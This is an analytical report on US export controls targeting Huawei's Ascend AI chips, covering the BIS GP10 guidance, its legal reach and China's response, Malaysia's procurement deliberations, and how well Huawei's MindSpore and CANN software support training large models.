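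DeepSeek wants the chips to run its models. But it and other leading Chinese developers still train mostly on Nvidia hardware, according to The Straits Times, and training is the work most exposed to the November rule. Soon after the rule took effect, the AI company Z.AI was behind schedule on its next flagship model. Its rival Moonshot warned that without overseas computing, the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year. If Ascend were already a full substitute for training, these companies would have less to fear from losing Nvidia. It is unclear whether a larger captive market will improve Huawei's software enough to change this.

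### The guidance of 13 May 2025

While the sales limits increased demand for Ascend inside China, BIS tried to suppress that demand worldwide. BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) concerns chips that have already been made illegally. General Prohibition 10, a provision of the EAR, forbids anyone to buy, sell, finance, store, use, transport or service an item subject to the regulations while knowing that an export violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it.

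BIS reasons that any chip that meets the 3A090 thresholds and comes from a designer with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China is probably subject to the EAR under the foreign direct product rule. This applies even if nobody has ever exported the chip from the United States, because its designer probably used American software or its foundry probably used American-derived equipment.

If the chip is subject to the EAR, its production probably needed BIS licences at several points. The designer needed one to send the design files to the foundry, and the foundry needed another to send the finished chip back, even if both companies are in China. A further licence requirement applied if certain companies on the Entity List, including Huawei, were involved.

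BIS concludes that making the chip "likely involved one or more violations" unless the companies obtained these licences. Anyone who later buys or uses the chip can then be liable under General Prohibition 10, even if they had no part in making it. The possible penalties are imprisonment, fines and loss of export privileges.

In the guidance, BIS applies this presumption to the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, and describes the list as "not exhaustive". The Ascend 950 came out later and is not listed, but the same reasoning applies because Huawei designed it, SMIC makes it on lines that include American equipment, and its TPP of 8,000 is well above 4,800. Buying the 950 to avoid the listed chips would therefore give a buyer little legal protection.

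Before dealing in such a chip, a company should ask its supplier to confirm that BIS authorised both the transfer of the production technology to the foundry and the delivery of the chip from the foundry. A supplier of Ascend chips could rarely confirm this truthfully, because BIS reviews licence applications involving Huawei under a presumption of denial, so the check works almost as a ban. BIS exempts only parties that obtain a chip solely for technical analysis, such as destructive testing to find out what it can do.

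BIS first announced the measure in stronger terms. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns That Using Huawei AI Chip 'Anywhere' Breaks Its Rules* (2025) quotes the original statement that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violates US export controls. According to the guidance itself, using the chips "risks violating" the controls, and the Commerce Department later changed its press release to similar wording. The guidance is less definite that using the chips is a violation, but it still addresses companies "in the United States and abroad". It also leaves room for a user to show that BIS had licensed a particular chip.

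### What counts as knowledge, and as use

General Prohibition 10 applies only to people who know of a violation. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness that a violation is highly probable, so a company that has read an official statement that Ascend chips probably involve violations will find it hard to claim it did not know. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) concludes that the guidance itself gives exporters "knowledge", although BIS did not issue it as a regulation. The firm adds that General Prohibition 10 can apply to banks that support a transaction without taking part in the export.

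*Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (Lichtenbaum, 2025) reaches the same conclusion about knowledge. Lichtenbaum, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, traces BIS's practice of warning a whole industry in advance to 2022, when it began publishing a list of aircraft that had flown into Russia or Belarus in apparent violation of US controls. BIS used the list to warn companies that servicing those planes could be an offence. Before then, it had mostly applied General Prohibition 10 to companies that reported their own illegal exports.

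The comparison also shows a weakness in the Ascend guidance. BIS could identify a particular aircraft and a flight it had made, but it presumes a violation for every Ascend chip of a given type without evidence about the individual chip. The presumption is strongest for 910C chips with TSMC dies obtained through an intermediary, because that violation is well documented. For chips with SMIC dies, the presumption depends more on BIS's account of how the foundry works, though SMIC's reliance on American equipment makes that account credible.

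BIS has also read the list of forbidden activities broadly. Lichtenbaum reports that its officials told industry groups that a supplier could be liable for shipping a part that someone else will build into a server containing an Ascend chip. They also considered some updates to software that supports the chip's use to be "servicing" it. He calls the legal basis unclear, because a company that sells a network card or a cable is arguably not using or servicing the Ascend chip. He urged BIS to publish its interpretation and reasoning.

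The point about updates matters for AI frameworks because General Prohibition 10 concerns the service performed on the chip, which can be subject to the EAR even when the software is not. Published code is generally outside the EAR, but under the officials' reading, an American company that maintained Ascend support in an open-source framework could not safely rely on that exemption. No court has endorsed this reading, but a company with cautious lawyers might avoid the work anyway.

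### China's response and the lack of visible enforcement

China's commerce ministry objected two days after the guidance appeared. Export Compliance Daily's *China Urges BIS to Rescind Guidance Outlining Restrictions on Huawei Ascend Chips* quotes a spokesperson who accused Washington of acting on "trumped-up charges" and urged it to correct its practices immediately. On 21 May 2025 the ministry warned that any organisation or person who carried out the US measures, or helped to do so, might be violating China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. A multinational operating in China could therefore face legal trouble there for refusing to use Ascend, and in the United States for using it.

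BIS does not appear to have publicly penalised anyone for using an Ascend chip. Large Chinese customers have kept buying Ascend chips, including ByteDance and Tencent, which also want American chips and could be denied them. The guidance has evidently not stopped Huawei from selling Ascend in China. It is more likely to deter buyers abroad, who can still choose Nvidia and so have less reason to take the risk.

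### Malaysia and other foreign buyers

Malaysia has come closest to testing the guidance in public. Six days after BIS issued it, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a plan to deploy 3,000 Ascend chips, but her office withdrew the statement the next day. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the government was leaning towards using the Ascend 910C, one of the three chips named in the guidance, for a national AI project worth 2 billion ringgit (about $494 million). Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project* identifies state-linked Telekom Malaysia as the project's manager.

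The purchase would make Malaysia the first foreign government known to have formally chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones. But Stan (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*, stressed that the government had signed nothing and that the number of chips was unclear. Сизов (2026), in *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США*, cited one person familiar with the discussions, who said that Malaysia regarded the choice as purely commercial. Huawei was also bidding to build an AI data centre for the Egyptian government, and the Trump administration was preparing a competing offer, so it was evidently not relying on the legal threat alone.

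The November 2026 rule complicated Malaysia's decision. It made Nvidia chips harder for many Malaysian buyers to obtain, which strengthened the commercial case for Ascend. It also gave the government more reason to avoid a dispute with Washington, because Malaysia's large data-centre industry depends on American chips and now needs US licences for many of them. The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the trade minister asked Washington to clarify the licensing requirements. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that the government told data centres they must comply with the US rules. By early December 2026, no decision for or against the 910C had become public.

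## What the controls did to MindSpore and Huawei's other AI software

Companies that buy Ascend chips have usually written their models in PyTorch and tuned them on Nvidia hardware. To run a model on Ascend, they can rewrite it in MindSpore or keep PyTorch and add a Huawei adapter called torch_npu. MindSpore and the adapter both pass their operations to CANN, which runs them on the chip.

### What developers must change

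To move a model to MindSpore, developers replace PyTorch's functions with MindSpore's in the model, the data loading and the training program. They then have to check that the new version calculates the same thing as the old one. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers at China Telecom and Huawei check this. They start with a tiny model on a single device and compare its results with those from the original hardware. Then they add devices and parameters until a difference appears.

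Exact agreement is impossible because computers round intermediate results, so adding the same numbers in a different order gives a slightly different total. The engineers therefore have to distinguish harmless rounding differences from real mistakes. Before one run on thousands of devices, the model's initial output matched, but the calculated adjustments to its parameters did not. The engineers traced the problem to a difference in how the frameworks handled weight decay, a routine step that shrinks parameters slightly during training.

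With the adapter, developers can keep most of their PyTorch code and run it on an Ascend device instead of an Nvidia one. They still have to replace anything written specifically for Nvidia, such as hand-tuned CUDA routines, and check the results on the new hardware. The adapter is also less reliable than PyTorch's built-in support for Nvidia. McMahon explains in *Can Huawei Take On Nvidia's CUDA?* that the adapter sits outside PyTorch's main code, so changes to PyTorch are not automatically tested against it. An update can therefore break a program on Ascend that still works on Nvidia.

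Huawei also offers ready-made training software for developers who don't want MindSpore. According to *MindVL* (2025), Huawei's MindSpeed libraries adapt Megatron-LM, an open-source library that Nvidia wrote for PyTorch. *MindSpeed RL* (2025) extends them to reinforcement learning, using an Ascend version of vLLM, a popular open-source program for running language models. Companies that train on Nvidia chips can export a finished model to ONNX, a common file format, and run it on Ascend.

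A company that cannot get Nvidia chips may need Ascend and CANN, but MindSpore is optional. US law left PyTorch available, so the controls gave developers no separate reason to change frameworks.

### MindSpore's adoption and its place in Chinese policy

The clearest published count of MindSpore's adoption comes from a 2025 report by MERICS, a German research institute. *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* reports that a search for MindSpore on Gitee, a Chinese code-sharing site, returned 684 results, while PyTorch and TensorFlow each returned more than 10,000.

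Search results are a crude measure because they count mentions of a name, not working systems. But Huawei hosts MindSpore's development on Gitee, so results from that site should, if anything, be biased in MindSpore's favour. MERICS found little adoption beyond Huawei's own models and some early industrial use. PaddlePaddle, a framework that the Chinese company Baidu released in 2016, had spread further in industry.

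MindSpore fits Beijing's stated aims well. In April 2025 President Xi Jinping called for an "independent and controllable" AI system covering both hardware and software. But the government spends most heavily on chips, partly through a 340 billion yuan investment fund announced in 2024, and leaves frameworks to large technology companies. This makes sense while the controls don't cover published code. MindSpore is useful to both Beijing and Huawei mainly as insurance in case that changes.

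### Huawei's work on PyTorch and CANN

Huawei has continued to work on PyTorch and TensorFlow as well as MindSpore. MERICS connects this with MindSpore's low adoption. In October 2023 Huawei joined the PyTorch Foundation, which governs PyTorch, as a premier member with a seat on the board. The existing premier members, including Nvidia, approved this unanimously. The foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, which had argued in 2019 that the Entity List restrictions did not apply to membership.

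CANN's faults affect developers whichever framework they use. McMahon quotes an intern who had to use the Ascend 910B because his company was short of computing power. The intern wrote in February 2025 that he could rarely find fixes for its bugs online and sometimes needed Huawei's engineers to fix them. Another developer complained in 2024 that public models needed extensive work by Huawei before they would run.

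MERICS expected a model written for the 910B to need significant changes to run on later Ascend chips, whereas CUDA lets new Nvidia chips run old software and old chips run new software. Huawei sent engineers to Baidu, Tencent and the speech-technology company iFlytek to help convert their code. Nvidia had done the same for early CUDA users, but the number of engineers a company has limits how many customers it can help this way.

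In August 2025 Huawei decided to make CANN open source, so that outside developers could find and correct faults themselves. A year later it declared success. 财联社's *华为：昇腾已跨过生态拐点 有能力有机会构建AI新生态* (2026) reports a statement of 19 September by Zhu Zhaosheng, a strategy executive in Huawei's computing business, that Ascend had passed the turning point in building its ecosystem. He gave several figures:

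- more than 5,200 people a month used the CANN open-source community on average
- developers from outside Huawei outnumbered its own
- the community added more than 30,000 lines of code a day
- developers had pretrained more than 40 language and multimodal models on Ascend

These numbers suggest a much more active developer community than the nearly silent forums McMahon found in 2025. They don't show how reliable CANN has become, because a large volume of new code can mean rapid improvement or many repairs. The statement, as reported, names PyTorch among the frameworks connected to Ascend but doesn't mention MindSpore.

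### Models trained on Ascend

Developers first pretrain a language model on a huge body of text, then refine it in post-training to follow instructions and carry out particular tasks. Running the finished model is called inference. Pretraining is the hardest test of Huawei's software because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks.

| Model | Date | Work done on Ascend | Chips | Framework |
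|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | 2021 | Pretraining | 2,048 Ascend 910 | MindSpore |
| Pangu Ultra | April 2025 | Pretraining | 8,192 Ascend | Probably PyTorch |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | May 2025 | Pretraining | About 6,000 Ascend | Unconfirmed |
| DeepSeek R2 | 2025 | Training, not completed | Unknown | Unconfirmed |
| TeleChat3-MoE, largest version | December 2025 | Pretraining | 8,192 Ascend | MindSpore |
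| GLM-Image | January 2026 | Training of one part | Undisclosed | MindSpore |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | June 2026 | Post-training | At least 1,000 Ascend 910C | Unconfirmed |
| Xing 4, 285-billion-parameter version | November 2026 | Pretraining | 8,192 Ascend 910C | MindSpore |
| openPangu-2.0-Pro | December 2026 | Low-precision training test | 1,024-process Ascend 950 cluster | Huawei's own, unnamed |

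#### Huawei's Pangu models

PanGu-α, a Chinese language model with up to 200 billion parameters, showed in 2021 that MindSpore could handle large-scale pretraining. Huawei's later models are weaker evidence of this. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) cites Megatron-LM, MindSpeed and Huawei's documentation for PyTorch on Ascend, which suggests, but does not prove, that Huawei trained the model with PyTorch.

*Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports performance comparable to DeepSeek's R1. The training run used 30 per cent of the Ascend chips' theoretical arithmetic speed. This is evidence about Ascend, but not about MindSpore unless the run is confirmed to have used that framework.

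The newest Pangu results come from the Ascend 950. Huawei released training code for the openPangu-2.0 family in September 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei open-sources openPangu-2.0 pretraining, SFT and RL code* (2026). In December the openPangu team described training the 505-billion-parameter Pro version mostly with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. 网易's *openPangu首发昇腾950低精度训练，全面解锁国产算力潜力* (2026) reports that the model's prediction error differed from a 16-bit run's by an average of 0.16 per cent across a trillion tokens (pieces of text).

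Overall training speed rose by only 24 per cent, although arithmetic on shorter numbers can run twice as fast. The team kept the most sensitive calculations at their original precision, and faster arithmetic does not remove delays in moving data between chips. The run still reached 51 per cent of the hardware's theoretical speed.

#### China Telecom's MindSpore models

The strongest case for MindSpore comes from China Telecom, a state-owned operator. Liu and colleagues used MindSpore throughout to train a series of models with between 105 billion and 1.1 trillion parameters. Several of the researchers worked for Huawei, so the project doesn't show how easily a company could use MindSpore without Huawei's help.

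*TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), from China Telecom's Xingchen AGI Lab, describes Xing 4, a successor to TeleChat with 285 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active for each token. The team designed it around the weaknesses of the Ascend 910C, which is strong at matrix multiplication but has less capacity for other operations and limited memory bandwidth. They chose 45 wide layers instead of 60 narrower ones so that the chip would spend more of its time on matrix multiplication, which made training about 10 per cent faster. China Telecom is now training versions of Xing 4 with a trillion parameters on Ascend.

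Huawei's announcement, reported in 第一财经's *中电信发布基于昇腾超节点训练千亿参数MoE大模型Xing4.1-Preview* (2026), confirms the chip count and the use of MindSpore. 量子位's *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026) reports that the finished model, Xing4.1-Preview, came joint third for agent tasks and third for coding in the November rankings of SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark. On agent tasks it was 0.4 points behind the leaders, which were "Flash" models, lighter versions of DeepSeek's and Z.ai's flagships. The result therefore does not show that Xing4.1-Preview matches the largest Chinese models.

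云鹏 (2026) notes in *国芯训国模，真交卷了* that many Chinese teams have adapted models for inference on domestic chips, but very few have trained a model of this size entirely on Chinese chips with a Chinese framework.

#### GLM-Image

The Chinese AI company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, used MindSpore for its image generator GLM-Image, but early reports overstated how much of the model was trained with it. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Debuts First Major Model Trained Fully on Huawei's AI Chip* describes the whole model as the product of Ascend chips and MindSpore. GLM-Image combines an autoregressive model, which generates a picture's content step by step, with a diffusion component that adds detail. In its own announcement, the MindSpore project credits Ascend and MindSpore with training only the autoregressive part, although the heading claims full training on Chinese technology.

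Z.ai did not disclose how many chips it used, according to *Refining Words in Pictures*. On DPG-Bench, which measures how well images match complex descriptions, GLM-Image scored 84.78 per cent, behind Seedream 4.5, which scored 88.63 per cent.

#### DeepSeek and other developers

Industry sources told CSIS in early 2025 that DeepSeek thought Huawei's Ascend chips and CANN software were years away from being a viable alternative to Nvidia. DeepSeek then tried to train its R2 model on Ascend. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI.

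In June 2026 a different team, made up of Huawei and three research institutions in Shenzhen, post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Ascend. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reports that the team updated all 1.6 trillion parameters. Training of this kind is harder than inference, but DeepSeek had already pretrained the model. The article relies on a social media post by the Shenzhen government and gives no test scores.

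DeepSeek itself has gone furthest with inference. By December 2026 it was serving its V4.1 Flash model to large numbers of users on Ascend 950 chips. The median wait for the first token of an answer was 277 milliseconds, with prompts averaging about 98,000 tokens. DeepSeek has published the code, so other Ascend users can reuse it.

Other Chinese training runs are harder to link to Huawei. Chi and Xu (2026) report in *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*, that ByteDance pretrained its Seed-OSS models on Chinese chips and that Meituan trained LongCat-2.0 on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese chips, but they don't name the chipmakers or frameworks. Huawei also has competition. Zhu claimed in September that Ascend was the only Chinese platform to support pretraining, but by November Alibaba was training its next Qwen model on chips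 from its T-Head unit, according to a headline from 第一财经.

### Do the controls backfire?

Critics of the controls argue that they strengthen Huawei by keeping Nvidia out of China, which gives Huawei customers, revenue, and the bug reports it needs to improve its software. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said they had given Chinese competitors motivation and government support. Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest in this argument, though the argument may still be right.

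According to Epoch AI, Chinese AI companies could help Huawei improve Ascend. Leading AI companies push chips to their limits and discover which operations are slow. The chipmaker then improves its software and adjusts its next design. Nvidia gained much of its software advantage this way, and Chinese companies that are short of computing power have a strong incentive to do the same work for Ascend. They may also share more about their models with Huawei than secretive Western companies would with a chipmaker, because they often publish the models anyway.

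DeepSeek failed in a training run on Ascend but later used the chips for large-scale inference, which fits this account. Epoch AI, however, considers the process to be at an early stage, with CANN still years behind CUDA.

The main reply is that Huawei cannot make enough chips to fully exploit a protected market. Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis both attribute this limit in 2026 mainly to a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which keeping Nvidia out of China does not ease. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, extra demand mostly means higher prices and longer waits. Higher prices can pay for more software engineers, but they do not give more developers access to the chips.

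The chip shortage limits Huawei's sales more than it limits what Huawei can learn from its customers, because a few skilled customers with large clusters can teach it a great deal. China Telecom's 8,192 chips equal only about 1 per cent of the Ascend units that Epoch AI estimates Huawei made in 2025, but they were enough to expose problems that don't appear on smaller systems. *TeleChat to Xing4* reports that changing how the host computers schedule their work made training 5–10 per cent faster on the full cluster, but only 1–2 per cent faster on 512 chips.

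The backfire argument is also stronger against some controls than others. Limits on Nvidia's sales increase demand for Ascend, while limits on chip manufacturing and memory reduce Huawei's ability to meet it. If Huawei had kept access to TSMC in 2020, it would probably have had more users and feedback several years earlier. Even so, CSIS concludes that export controls can at best slow China's progress.

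The effect of US controls is difficult to separate from that of Chinese industrial policy. Beijing was already ordering public bodies to replace foreign technology before the 2020 manufacturing rules, and it later discouraged purchases of Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to allow. But Beijing's policy is partly a reaction to the controls. MERICS says they reinforced Beijing's view that dependence on foreign technology is a security risk.

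The timing of Huawei's decisions does not establish whether the controls caused them either. Huawei decided to open CANN in the same month that Washington agreed to license Nvidia's H20, and shortly after China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia. Huawei also had an ordinary commercial reason to open CANN, which was competing with a far more popular product. China Telecom is state-owned and might have chosen Ascend and MindSpore even without the controls.

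Epoch AI finds that Chinese AI developers use more domestic chips than before but still choose Nvidia when they can get it. This suggests they use Ascend mainly because of restrictions and political pressure, though it does not show whether US or Chinese measures matter more. Even if the protected market improves CANN, MindSpore may gain little, because a better CANN also makes PyTorch work better on Ascend.
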